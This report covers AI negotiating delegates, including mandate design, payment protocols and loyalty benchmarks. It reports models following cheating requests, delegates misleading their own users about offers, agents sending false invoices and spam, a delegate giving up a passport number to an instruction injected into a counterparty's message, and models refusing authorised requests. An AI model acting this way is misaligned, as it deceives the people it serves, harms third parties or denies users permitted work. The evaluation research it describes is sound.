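People instruct language models in words, and Köbis and colleagues tested this separately with 390 participants. About 25% asked for some cheating, a share similar to that with written rules, and they asked human agents to cheat about as often as they asked machines. But the machines complied far more often. Without extra safeguards, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 98% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, and Llama 3.3 followed 79%. In a similar task about reporting income for tax, the models followed about 60% of such requests. Human agents followed only about 25% to 40% across the two tasks, even though refusing cost them money. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's message.

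The 15% figure probably overstates the danger in a car sale. Lying was the only way to earn more from a die roll, while a delegate told to "get the best price" can honestly find more buyers or point to the service records. The models are also from 2023 and 2024. Still, a principal shouldn't assume that a delegate will refuse to invent a rival bidder, as a human broker might.

The findings on fairness and dishonesty are compatible if delegation's effect depends on how much the principal has to spell out. De Melo and colleagues asked people to choose an exact response to each offer, so participants had to decide how to treat the other player. The profit dial let people avoid that decision. People can also avoid it by leaving the choice to the machine, as in an experiment where they drove small robotic cars over the internet (Shirado et al., 2023, *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic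 driving coordination experiments with humans*). Automatic safety systems weakened the drivers' habit of returning favours.

This explanation doesn't account for why even people who wrote exact rules for the die rolls were less honest than those who reported for themselves. Perhaps they felt freer to cheat because a false report, unlike a low offer in the ultimatum game, hurt no other player. For a car seller, "don't mention other buyers unless they exist" is still a safer instruction than "do whatever it takes".

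### When the principal stays involved

The delegate in Zhu and colleagues' game couldn't consult its principal, but many current products can consult their users. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested what difference this makes in 11,200 negotiations across eight models and seven games, including the sale of a used car. Language models also played the users, so the results may not carry over to real people.

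In one version, a delegate received its user's preferences in writing and then worked alone. In the other, it had to learn the preferences by talking to the user, could ask for guidance during the negotiation, and needed the user's consent before closing a deal. The opposing delegate worked alone in both versions.

Delegates with a user present earned 13.7% more on average. They made about five offers instead of three and usually conceded in smaller steps. The gain was 36% in a simple sale of one item but 1.4% in the used-car game, and there was no clear gain in two games about dividing several kinds of goods. A user who talked to the delegate only at the start produced about half the average gain, and one who kept replying with phrases such as "I'll leave it to you" produced none, so the advantage came from what the user told the delegate.

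These results are consistent with the human filter, because Zhu and colleagues measured a group's total surplus, while Pan and colleagues measured what one side earned, sometimes at the other's expense. That side's advantage might therefore shrink if both delegates could consult their users.

Having a user present also made the delegates less truthful. They presented a flexible preference as a firm limit in 17% of negotiations, up from 3% when they worked alone. Misleading or otherwise improper conduct towards the counterparty rose from 2.6% to 5.5%. In 14% of negotiations a delegate misled or unfairly pressured its own user, for example by falsely claiming that a seller had refused to lower the price. Some of the increase in misconduct is unavoidable, since a delegate can't mislead a user who isn't there. Delegates that behaved badly earned no more than the others. Models differed widely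 in how often they misled or unfairly pressured their users, with Claude Haiku 4.5 doing so in 50% of negotiations and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.6%.

### Choosing between advice, coaching and delegation

Full delegation works best when the principal's preferences are clear. Players in the trading game knew exactly what each chip was worth to them, so the model could calculate which trades would help. Someone who wants a lower phone bill is in a similar position. A seller who doesn't yet know how to weigh a higher price against a two-week delay should ask for advice, or at least talk it through with the delegate first. Pan and colleagues' results support having that conversation, but they come only from tests with simulated users.

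Delegation also suits repeated deals, because a firm can write one set of instructions and use it for hundreds of similar negotiations. Walmart, for example, uses AI agents from Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, and they close deals in days instead of weeks or months, according to *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*. But one bad instruction affects every deal. None of these experiments tested long-term use, so the case for delegation here rests mainly on the time it saves.

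The case for using the AI only as an adviser is stronger when the two sides will deal with each other again. An equal swap of chips may earn less today but build goodwill, which none of these experiments counted as a gain. People may also be less generous to a machine. In de Melo and colleagues' first experiment, they offered 6.3 tickets to someone else's agent and 7.3 to a person. Delegating may not be offensive in itself, though. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people treated a language model about equally well whether the other player had chosen to use it or the experiment had assigned it at random. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports that people cooperate as much with language-model agents that act fairly as with other people. Nearly all of this evidence comes from anonymous strangers, so it is a weak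 guide to dealing with a neighbour or a regular supplier.

The case for coaching is the weakest. Few players preferred it, most ignored the coach's comments, and it produced no clear gain. It might still suit someone who has to negotiate in person or wants to get better at it. Zhu and colleagues saw no sign that players improved from one game to the next, but the players had little time to learn in three short games.

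High stakes are a reason to keep the final decision, mainly because mistakes cost more. The experiments offer little direct evidence on this because participants played for small sums. Zhu and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, a compromise in which the delegate acts on its own and the principal has a short time to cancel each move. For a single car sale, it makes sense to let a delegate find buyers and exchange offers but require the seller's approval before it accepts one. The seller should read the buyer's actual messages before approving, because the delegates in Pan and colleagues' study misreported the negotiation to their users about 13% of the time.

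## Writing the mandate: preferences, limits and when to ask

Approving the final deal is only one of the controls a car seller can write into the mandate. A request such as "sell my car for a good price" leaves out most of the others, and the model will fill the gaps with guesses. A fuller mandate might look like this:

| Part | The seller's instruction |
|---|---|
| Goals and trade-offs | Get a high price, but count each week's delay as $150 lost and the winter tyres as worth $100 |
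| Reservation value | $12,000, the dealer's offer |
| Accept alone | $13,200 or more |
| Ask first | $12,000 up to $13,200, or any offer that isn't all cash |
| Refuse | Less than $12,000 |
| Secrets | The dealer's offer, all the price limits, the deadline and the home address |
| Forbidden conduct | Inventing other buyers, hiding known faults, taking a deposit |
| Deadline | 6 p.m. on the last day of the month |
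| Changes | Only from the seller, through the app, with immediate effect |

Sellers may struggle to put a figure on a week's delay, but most can choose between two concrete deals. Suppose $13,000 today and $13,300 in two weeks seem equally good. A week's delay then costs this seller $150, and the delegate can score any cash offer:

score = price − 150 × weeks of delay − 100 if the tyres are included

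An offer of $12,900 today scores 12,900. An offer of $13,200 in a week, tyres included, is slightly better, scoring 12,950. The price limits should apply to this score. Otherwise the delegate could accept $13,200 from a buyer who wants to pay in eight weeks, which scores 12,000 and is no better than going to the dealer today.

The delegate should refuse offers below $12,000 but keep talking, since a buyer who starts at $11,800 may go higher. It needs the seller's consent for prices between $12,000 and $13,200, the ask-first band. The band has to cover offers the delegate makes as well as offers it receives. If the delegate proposes $12,600 and the buyer says yes, the seller may be legally bound by a deal they never approved. The delegate should either ask the seller before naming a price in the band or tell the buyer that the seller still has to agree.

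The $13,200 threshold should be as secret as the floor, because a buyer who knows it has little reason to offer more. The home address can stay secret until the seller approves a visit, an instruction that would have helped Robb with his keyboard.

The list of forbidden conduct matters because a model given a goal without limits may pursue it in ways its principal would never accept. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven leading models each received $300, a computer and the instruction to "make as much money as possible". Over 72 hours, Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it hadn't done, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and spammed them. Together, the seven models earned nothing and lost nearly $3,200. The experiment is better evidence that goals without limits are dangerous than that bans work. Köbis and colleagues'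 die-roll experiments offer some support for bans, since an explicit ban was their most effective safeguard.

The deadline should end the delegate's authority and cancel its open offers. It should also fall before the seller's alternative disappears. If the dealer's offer expires on the 28th, a delegate that keeps bargaining until the end of the month could leave the seller with no buyer.

### When the mandate goes out of date

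Suppose a buyer offers $12,300 on Monday. The delegate asks the seller, who approves the price if the buyer can pay by Thursday. On Tuesday morning the dealer raises its offer to $12,500, so the seller raises the floor to $12,500 in the app. That afternoon the buyer confirms that the money is ready. The delegate, still relying on Monday's approval, accepts $12,300. The seller gets $200 less than the dealer offered, even though the delegate asked before accepting.

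Changing the floor wasn't enough, because Monday's approval was still in force. An offer of $12,400 that the delegate had already sent to another buyer would cause the same problem. Raising the floor should therefore cancel earlier approvals and withdraw any open offers below it. Any agents the delegate has passed work to need the new figure too.

The delegate should also check for changes to the mandate immediately before it commits. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. In its experiments, each simulated user had a delegate, and the delegates shared resources such as the money for a group food order. Blocking the delegates from ordering until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than running the task again. For the car, ordinary software could block any acceptance that relies on an old version of the mandate.

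The seller may also want to revoke the mandate altogether. Revoking it should stop the delegate from sending messages as well as from accepting offers. The seller should also tell any buyer with an open offer that the mandate has been revoked, because the buyer has no other way of knowing.

### Project Swap

A person can state a price floor in a few words, but preferences can be much harder to convey. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested how well a short conversation conveys them. It was a more controlled sequel to the company's *Project Deal*, in which delegates had traded employees' belongings.

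Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, about what they liked to read. Each then sent a delegate running on Claude to an open trading floor, where the delegates pitched their books, haggled and made deals. The aim was for everyone to get a summer read they would enjoy.

Participants also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared each person's ranking with their delegate's. After a five-minute chat, the delegates put 61% of the possible pairs of books in the same order as their principals did, compared with 50% for random guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but a delegate choosing between two of the books would still pick the one its principal liked less about two times in five.

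The delegates traded well, but the market fell short, mostly because they didn't know enough about the people they represented. Good bargaining can't make up for this, because a delegate that wrongly thinks its principal prefers history to crime novels will bargain for the wrong book.

Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected the negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The briefing can still matter, because an instruction to bargain harder, for example, gives a delegate no information about its principal's taste.

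A person selling a car can explain what they want on price more easily than a reader can describe their taste in books. But the seller's feelings about delays, part-exchange or strangers at the door may be just as hard to convey in five minutes. As a quick check, the seller can have the delegate rank a few sample offers before it contacts any buyers. If it ranks $13,100 from someone who wants three test drives above $13,000 from someone who will collect the car tonight, a seller who prefers the quick sale can correct it.

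### The cost of asking

No briefing covers everything, so a delegate acting for a seller sometimes has to ask the seller questions. But this takes up the seller's time, and the buyer may lose interest while waiting.

Suppose the dealer's offer is still $12,000, each question takes $10 worth of the seller's attention, and there is a 5% chance that the buyer leaves before the seller answers. Losing a buyer who has offered $13,200 would cost the seller $1,200, so asking costs $10 + 0.05 × $1,200 = $70 on average. If the buyer has offered $12,200, asking costs $20 on average.

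The benefit of asking also differs between the two offers. If the seller would reject $12,200 half the time, and would gain an average of $200 from each rejection, asking is worth $100. If the seller would reject $13,200 only one time in ten, for the same average gain, asking is worth $20. The delegate should therefore ask about the lower offer and accept the higher one. The figures are invented, but they show why the ask-first band belongs at the lower end of the acceptable prices.

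The calculation assumes that the seller reads each question properly. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* says that when a task involves dozens of actions, users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval, which is known as approval fatigue. A seller who has approved forty harmless replies may also approve one that gives out their home address.

Even experienced users run short of attention. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. The study covered office work and programming, where a delay mostly holds up the user's own work, but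 in a negotiation the counterparty has to wait too.

A delegate that asks too rarely may ask too late to be useful. Suppose it lowers the price from $14,500 to $12,400 and first consults the seller when a deal is ready. The seller can still say no, but the buyer has seen the delegate agree to $12,400 and will be reluctant to pay $13,000. If the delegate had asked at $13,200, before cutting further, the seller would have had more choice.

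### Approving each step or the whole plan

In some of Anthropic's products, users can set a separate permission for each action: always allow, ask for approval, or block. Claude might read a calendar freely, for example, but need approval to send an invitation. This works well for simple tasks. For longer ones, Anthropic added a "Plan Mode" to Claude Code, its programming tool. Claude presents its whole plan for the user to edit and approve before it acts, and the user can still step in later. Anthropic says the overall strategy tends to be where users most want to exercise judgment.

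A plan for the car might be to list it at $14,500, answer questions about its history, come down to $13,200 in small steps, and arrange viewings in a supermarket car park. The seller can review the plan once, carefully, instead of approving forty separate messages.

But a seller's plan, unlike a programmer's, has to deal with an opponent. The buyer might offer a motorcycle and $9,000, or say that a mechanic has found rust, and the plan won't cover either. Programmers can also undo most mistakes, whereas a seller can't make a buyer forget a concession. Approving a plan therefore works better in a negotiation if the delegate still has to ask before taking a few steps that are hard to reverse, such as giving out the address, going below $13,200 or handing over the car.

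Whether a delegate asks at the right time depends partly on the model recognising when it is unsure. Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. On complex tasks, Claude checks in about twice as often as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. These figures don't measure how often it asks the right question.

### Enforcing limits outside the model

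Ordinary software can enforce the price limits, as Kasbah's code did, even if the model fails to apply them or a buyer persuades it to accept less. Suppose the delegate can accept an offer only by submitting the price to a program. The program can block offers below $12,000, hold those from $12,000 to $13,200 until the seller approves, and let higher ones through.

The program can check only what passes through it. If the delegate can also write emails, it might tell the buyer "$11,900 is fine, see you on Saturday" without calling the program. A marketplace can close this gap by treating a deal as final only when both sides press its "accept" button. In a private sale by email, the seller could tell buyers at the start that nothing is agreed until the owner confirms it.

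Buyers can limit how much money a delegate has access to. A prepaid card with $14,000 on it stops a delegate from spending $15,000, whatever the seller says. A cap on each purchase is weaker, since a delegate limited to $200 per purchase can still spend $2,000 in ten purchases. Neither kind of cap stops the delegate from buying the wrong car, or from paying $14,000 for one it could have bought for $13,000.

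### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

A card limit covers only the amount, but a payment mandate can also specify what the delegate may buy. The mandate is a digital document that the user signs with a secret key. Other companies can check the signature and would notice if anyone had changed the text.

Google announced the best-known system of this kind, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. It originally had three types of mandate. In an example from *Agents of Commerce*, a buyer wants a particular pair of running shoes as soon as they go on sale. An intent mandate sets the rules for the purchase, such as the maximum price, size and colour. A cart mandate describes the actual order, and a payment mandate authorises the payment. Constellation Research's *Google's Agent Payments Protocol fleshes out AI agent commerce* explains that someone shopping live would approve the final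 cart, while someone who left the purchase to an agent would need a more detailed intent mandate.

The current version, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, reorganises these into a checkout mandate, which covers what the delegate buys, and a payment mandate, which covers how the user pays. Each can be open, containing only the user's conditions, or closed, authorising one specific purchase. The old intent mandate roughly corresponds to the open versions, and the old cart mandate to the closed checkout mandate.

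Suppose the car's new owner wants a set of winter tyres for no more than $400 and won't be around to approve the purchase. It would go like this:

1. The delegate repeats back what it thinks the user wants. The user confirms this with a fingerprint or similar check, on a screen that ordinary software controls without a language model, and signs the two open mandates. They contain the tyre size, the budget, an expiry time and a code that identifies the delegate, so that no other agent can use them.
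2. The delegate finds a shop, which prepares an order for $380 and signs it.
3. The delegate signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both include a code calculated from the shop's order, which would no longer match if anyone changed the tyres or the price.
4. The company that holds the user's card details compares the closed payment mandate with the user's conditions. If the payment fits, the company releases a payment credential for this order.
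5. The shop checks that the checkout mandate matches its order and meets the user's conditions. Its payment processor checks that the credential is for this order and takes the money.
6. The shop and the processor send receipts, which people can later use as evidence in a dispute.

The process is simpler if the user is available, because they see the final order and sign the closed mandates directly. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a merchant that isn't sure it can meet a vague request can also require the user to come back and confirm.

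All of these checks run in ordinary code. The designers treat the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so the other companies don't have to trust anything it tells them. One rule relies more on the agent's good behaviour. The agent must not use another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the last one, which is meant to stop it from buying two sets of tyres on one authorisation. A cautious card company would keep its own record of which mandates an agent has used.

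The user also has to choose where to put the $400 limit. It belongs in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment companies, because the checkout mandate goes to the shop. A shop that processes its own payments might still see the limit. By then the two sides have agreed on the price, but the shop could remember the limit for next time.

AP2 suits purchases from businesses that have installed it. It is little help to someone selling a car privately, who needs to limit what the delegate can accept rather than what it can spend.

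### Other payment schemes

Eco, a payments company, sorts AP2 and several schemes that overlap with it by the stage of a purchase they cover. It puts AP2 and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol under authorisation, and the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe under checkout.

| Scheme | Who developed it | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Payments Protocol | Google; now at the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body | Proves what the user authorised and ties the payment to one order |
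| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | Helps a shop tell an approved agent from an unknown bot |
| Agent Pay | Mastercard | Gives an approved agent a token to use in place of the card number |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | Lets an agent place an order and pay with a restricted token |
| Intent Services (proposed) | EMVCo, a standards body owned by the card networks | Would let payment companies look up what the user authorised |

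Stripe's token works only with one seller, up to a set amount and until a set time, so it limits the damage from a bad purchase much as a prepaid card does. AP2 can also check the goods, so it could block an order for tyres of the wrong size. But someone first has to define each condition precisely enough for software to test, such as "size 205/55 R16" rather than "good in snow".

EMVCo's proposal is closer to AP2. EMVCo's service would let companies record, retrieve and manage the user's authorisation before, during and after a payment, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Many consumers would rather approve payments themselves. PYMNTS found that 56% would let an AI agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let one authorise a payment.

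No single standard has won, and PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that none will. Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are instead working to make their protocols compatible, according to McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026). Until they succeed, a buyer's delegate may be able to prove its authority at one shop but not at another.

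### What a signature can prove

A valid signature is strong evidence that someone with the user's key approved a particular text and that nobody has changed it since. In AP2, it also lets a shop confirm that the delegate had permission to buy these tyres at this price. This largely answers a question from Andrew Shikiar, the head of the FIDO Alliance, who asks in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) who is really behind a transaction that an agent starts.

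AP2 goes too far in describing its mandates as proof of the user's intent. A user may sign without reading, especially after approving ten similar requests that day. They may also confirm a mandate that is wrong. If their car needs 17-inch tyres and the mandate says 16-inch, every check will pass but the tyres won't fit. Working out what the user wants was the main difficulty in Project Swap, and AP2 leaves each agent's developer to decide how the agent does it.

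When the user isn't there to approve the final order, the user signs only the conditions, and the delegate signs for the purchase. The delegate's signature is no evidence that it looked for a better deal. If another shop was selling the same tyres for $320, the $380 order would still pass every check.

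## Testing whether a delegate serves its principal

To learn whether a delegate looks for good terms, keeps secrets and asks when it should, someone has to test how it behaves.

A delegate can close every deal by giving in, so counting closed deals, the simplest test, is not enough to show that it serves its principal. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested a simple program that accepted the first offer it received. The program reached a deal in all 1,435 test negotiations, but in 99% of them the terms were worse than any its principal would accept.

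### Five duties as checks on a log

The law judges human agents by what they owe their principals. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of American law by the American Law Institute, sets out these duties. Liu turned five of them into measures based on the log of a negotiation, which records every message, offer and request for approval. For the car sale, the checks might look like this:

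| Duty | What the delegate owes the seller | What to look for in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Acting for the seller's benefit | No deal below the seller's current reservation value |
| Obedience | Staying within its authority | An earlier approval for every deal in the ask-first band |
| Confidentiality | Keeping the seller's secrets | No secret in anything sent to the buyer |
| Candour | Telling the truth | Offers reported to the seller match the buyer's real offers, and claims about the car match the records |
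| Diligence | Making a proper effort | A counter-offer, new evidence or another remedy when the buyer refuses to move |

A tester can check whether a delegate leaks secrets by planting distinctive ones, such as an invented account balance, and using software to search the delegate's messages for them. A leaked price limit is harder to detect, because the delegate may propose the same figure as an ordinary offer. Liu counts the limit as revealed only if it appears in a sentence with words such as "the lowest we can accept", and ignores sentences that just repeat the other side's offer.

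Liu's loyalty check is narrower than the legal duty of loyalty. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes loyalty in a company as putting the company's interests before one's own. A delegate that favoured buyers who paid its provider a commission would break that duty, but it would pass Liu's check if the price stayed above $12,000.

Other projects use a language model to judge the delegate's conduct. LoyaltyEval, which Inyoung Cheong described on Consumer Reports' innovation blog in 2025, compiles a handbook of loyalty rules from the Restatements and related legal sources. According to Liu, it tests whether a model acting as judge notices violations in invented scenarios, so it tests the judge more than any delegate. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Benchmarking and Evaluation (Agent Ratings)*, part of a joint project with Consumer Reports, recommends such judges as fast and easy to scale.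 These judges can also catch a paraphrased secret that a text search would miss, but they make mistakes.

Greenwood's *Loyal Agent Evals* (2026) takes the delegate's duties from a written contract between the user and the company offering the agent. The consumer terms of four leading AI products generally don't accept such duties, although Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) proposes that developers and deployers should owe users a duty of loyalty. Greenwood gave the contract to GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, and a judge passed the model on 33 of 40 consumer scenarios and all 7 business ones. One notable failure was that the model declined requests the user had authorised. The check for conflicts of interest applied to only two of the consumer scenarios, so a perfect score on it means little.

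### Liu's benchmark

Liu's benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, contains 252 situations, ranging from refunds and medical bills to the sale of used goods. Each has seven versions that differ in the counterparty's tactics, for a total of 1,764 scenarios. Liu used 1,435 of these for testing and the rest for development.

The delegate receives a mandate much like the car seller's, along with private facts, many of them irrelevant to the deal. In 30% of scenarios the principal tightens the limit partway through, and in 10% no acceptable deal exists, so the delegate should walk away.

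The counterparty follows fixed rules, so every delegate faces the same opponent. In the car sale, the buyer would start low and move a set fraction of the way towards its limit after each refusal or counter-offer. Good evidence, such as service records, would raise that limit. If the delegate revealed that the seller would take $12,000, the buyer would offer $12,000 and go no higher. If it revealed a deadline, the buyer would concede no more than half of the surplus.

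Liu's main measure is faithful success. The delegate must reach a deal within the mandate if one is possible and make no deal otherwise, without breaching loyalty, obedience or confidentiality. Liu reports candour and diligence separately.

All 17 language models in the test were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Liu also wrote several simple rule-based programs for comparison. In this table, a surplus of 0 means a deal at the principal's limit, and 1 means the best deal a faithful delegate could have reached.

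| Delegate | Faithful success | Deals closed | Average surplus | Revealed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful program | 92% | 82% | 0.70 | 0% |
| Careful program that states its limit | 0% | 60% | 0.00 | 100% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the best model | 75% | 82% | 0.32 | 2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, the largest model | 38% | 53% | 0.12 | 18% |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B, among the worst | 6% | 44% | −0.01 | 80% |
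| Program that accepts the first offer | 0% | 100% | −1.48 | 100% |

The best model closed as many deals as the careful program but got less than half the surplus. A deal can count as a faithful success even at a poor price, so anyone buying such a service should look at both figures.

Across all 17 models, 48% of the agreements involved at least one breach. The share ranged from 18% for the best model to 96% for the smallest. Models that closed more deals generally had more faithful successes too, but a seller can't judge from the number of deals whether a particular deal was a good one.

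Most models revealed their principal's limit much more often than they broke it. They agreed to terms beyond the limit in 1% to 26% of negotiations and revealed it in 2% to 80%. In one case, Gemma-4-26B-A4B threatened a formal complaint unless it got at least $145, its principal's limit, and the other side then paid exactly that. Delegates also sometimes missed changes to their mandates. After the principal tightened the limit, 13% of the agreements they reached satisfied only the old one.

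The most effective pressure was an instruction hidden in the counterparty's message. For example, one message included a fake compliance check instructing AI agents to confirm the account holder's passport number and home address, and Gemma-4-12B supplied both. Such instructions raised the share of negotiations with a breach by 16 percentage points. False deadlines and invented company rules made almost no difference on average. Lowball offers cut faithful success by 7 points, and refusing to concede cut it by 9. When an institution refused to concede, delegates appealed to a higher level within it only 56% of the time, although this was always possible. Liu calls this "escalation", which here does not mean consulting the principal.

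### The price of revealing a limit

Liu also measured the effect of revealing a limit. Two small models played the same scenarios twice, and in the second run the delegate's first message included a sentence, added by software, that stated the principal's limit. In scenarios where both runs ended in a deal and the delegate hadn't revealed the limit by itself, the added sentence reduced one model's share of the available surplus by 0.30 and the other's by 0.32. If the best price the seller's delegate could have reached was $14,000, the loss would be about $600. Across all scenarios where a deal was possible, the models' deal rates also fell, by 18 and 11 percentage points.

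These are worst-case figures because the scripted counterparty always exploits what it learns, whereas Liu cites research showing that language models often fail to use a limit they know. But the benchmark misses secrets that a delegate paraphrases or reveals through the pattern of its offers.

The scenarios are also synthetic and in English, and Liu tested no frontier commercial model. The open models ran with extended reasoning switched off or set low, which may have hurt their scores. Liu wrote the careful program with some knowledge of how the scenarios were built, so its 92% score is an upper reference point rather than a fair comparison.

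*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on commercial models. Models wrote replies in bargaining, complaint and application scenarios, and another model then tried to work out the principal's secrets from each reply. Weighting each secret by how damaging it was, the study found that Claude Opus 4.8 gave away 11% of the private information, GPT-5.5 gave away 19%, and three small open models gave away 37% to 58%. These rates are for a single reply, and a delegate that writes ten has more chances to reveal something.

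### Refusing too much

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) introduced PrincipalBench, a benchmark that tests delegates for over-refusal as well as disloyalty. It tests for both because a delegate asked to sell a car could keep every secret by saying nothing, but it wouldn't sell the car. The benchmark has 75 items of six types, and a language model plays the counterparty.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
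|---|---|---|
| Leakage | The delegate reveals a secret | It tells the buyer that the seller's minimum is $12,000 |
| Capitulation | It gives way under pressure | The buyer threatens to leave, and it accepts $11,500 |
| Posture | It weakens the principal's position without stating a secret | It says the seller seems motivated |
| Authoring | It puts a secret or concession in a document | The car's listing says "willing to take $12k" |
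| Moderation | It fails to protect a third party | It names the witnesses to a workplace incident |
| Sanity | It refuses a harmless request | It won't summarise the seller's own notes for the seller |

Li and Shi tested 13 models on 36 of the items, each under three sets of instructions. Nine were selective, resisting the counterparty's probing while still doing what the principal wanted, and failed less than 20% of the time. Three refused so much that they failed most of the time: GPT-5-mini (54%), GPT-5 (71%) and Qwen3.5-27B (75%). These three leaked secrets in only 3% of conversations but wrongly refused something in 67%. A benchmark that counted only leaks would have ranked them first. GLM-4.6 fell in between, at 46%.

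The split also appeared without any loyalty instructions and on new items that Li and Shi wrote later. But they didn't test the same models on ordinary requests, so the three may just be cautious in general. Results can also differ sharply between benchmarks. In Liu's benchmark, Qwen3.5-27B closed 74% of its deals and revealed its principal's limit in a third of negotiations, which doesn't suggest excessive caution. A firm choosing a model should therefore test it on the kind of negotiation the firm does.

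Li works for Pine AI, which sells delegates of this kind, so the company has a commercial interest in how people measure loyalty. But the study didn't compare Pine's product with rival products, and the test items are public.

Li and Shi found that their attempts to reduce leakage tended to increase over-refusal, and vice versa. They tried new instructions, several kinds of training and more training data, but no version did well on both. They conclude that the trade-off is structural.

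A later result makes that conclusion look too strong. Huang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a different method and tested it on PrincipalBench. Over-refusal fell from 42% to 11%, while leakage fell slightly, from 12% to 10%. They tested the method on only one model, and the drop in leakage amounts to about two conversations in 108. Still, the result shows that a model can become much more cooperative without leaking more.

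### How good was the deal?

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, published in May 2026, focuses on how well a delegate bargains. Its first measure, outcome optimality, is the share of the available value that the delegate wins for its principal. For a car seller with a limit of $12,000 and a buyer with a limit of $14,000,

seller's outcome optimality = (price − 12,000) / 2,000

A price of $12,300 scores 0.15, and an even split scores 0.5. The buyer's score is always 1 minus the seller's, so two delegates can't both score well on price.

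The second measure, due diligence, compares each of the delegate's decisions with what a simple "reasonable agent" program would have done in the same position. Such an agent gathers information before acting, opens with a favourable position and concedes only after trying better options. Combining the two measures separates skill from luck:

| | Low due diligence | High due diligence |
|---|---|---|
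| **Good outcome** | Lucky | Robust |
| **Poor outcome** | Negligent | Ineffective |

Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on scheduling meetings and buying products. The models completed nearly every task, but their outcome optimality as buyers was at or close to zero, as if they had paid almost $14,000 for the car. GPT-4.1 was negligent in 95% of purchases. The other three were ineffective in about 90%, meaning they took sensible steps but still got a poor price. All four models did better at scheduling, where each was robust in more than half of the tasks.

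Buyers scored much higher in a version of the purchasing test that Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), also at Microsoft, adapted for *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*. Under the same scoring formula, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.80, equivalent to paying $12,400 for the car, and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.985. Different opponents or changes to the game may explain the higher scores. Either way, the earlier near-zero scores don't show that these models are always bad buyers. Outcome optimality is best for comparing delegates that face the same opponent under the same rules.

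It also treats every counterparty alike, as Microsoft acknowledges. Bargaining for the last $50 may be fine with a stranger, but a firm may want its delegate to accept a somewhat worse deal from a supplier the firm will need next year.

### What makes a delegate more loyal

The easiest remedy is a better set of instructions. Li and Shi studied more than 50 failed conversations and wrote a loyalty prompt with seven rules. These include treating the counterparty as a stranger whose claims the delegate can't verify, and never naming the principal's limit. With the prompt, Qwen3-32B's failure rate fell from 25% to 12%, but GPT-5-mini's rose from 44% to 76%. The prompt can also make a delegate mistake its principal for the counterparty. In 12 test cases designed to provoke this, the delegate refused its principal's request 9 times. Labelling each message with its sender reduced the refusals to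 3.

Other prompts have had mixed results too. Microsoft told delegates to consult all available sources and push for the best outcome. This raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.12 in purchasing and 0.21 in scheduling but barely helped GPT-4.1. When Huang and colleagues prompted models to reason about loyalty, leakage fell from 19% to 16% for GPT-5.5 and rose from 11% to 12% for Claude Opus 4.8.

The next option, having ordinary software check binding steps, can enforce the limit but can't keep it secret.

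Companies can also change the model itself. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Li and Shi had a small model hold conversations, then trained it to give each possible next word the same probability that a larger model with the loyalty prompt gave it. They wanted the small model to behave loyally without the prompt.

In reinforcement learning, a model negotiates many times, and training strengthens the behavior that earned higher rewards. Hua and colleagues' method, SocialRL, rewards the quality of the final deal. Huang and colleagues instead had an opponent try to work out the principal's secrets from each reply. They scored task progress and leakage from 0 to 1, and the reward was progress minus half the leakage.

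| Method and model | Measured gain | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty prompt on Qwen3.5-9B (Liu) | Negotiations with a leaked secret fell from 54% to 35% | Deals fell from 59% to 26%, and faithful success from 30% to 23% |
| Software check on the same model (Liu) | Deals beyond the limit fell from 4% to 0%, and unauthorised steps from 12% to 2% | Secrets leaked in 57% of negotiations, about the same as before |
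| Distillation into an 8-billion-parameter model (Li and Shi) | Failures fell from 48 to 39 in 108 conversations | A second judge found almost no gain, and results were about 10 points worse on new items |
| SocialRL on a 4-billion-parameter model (Hua and colleagues) | Share of surplus won in purchases rose from 0.17 to 0.84 | Invented evidence in a similar game, and worse results in some other kinds of negotiation |
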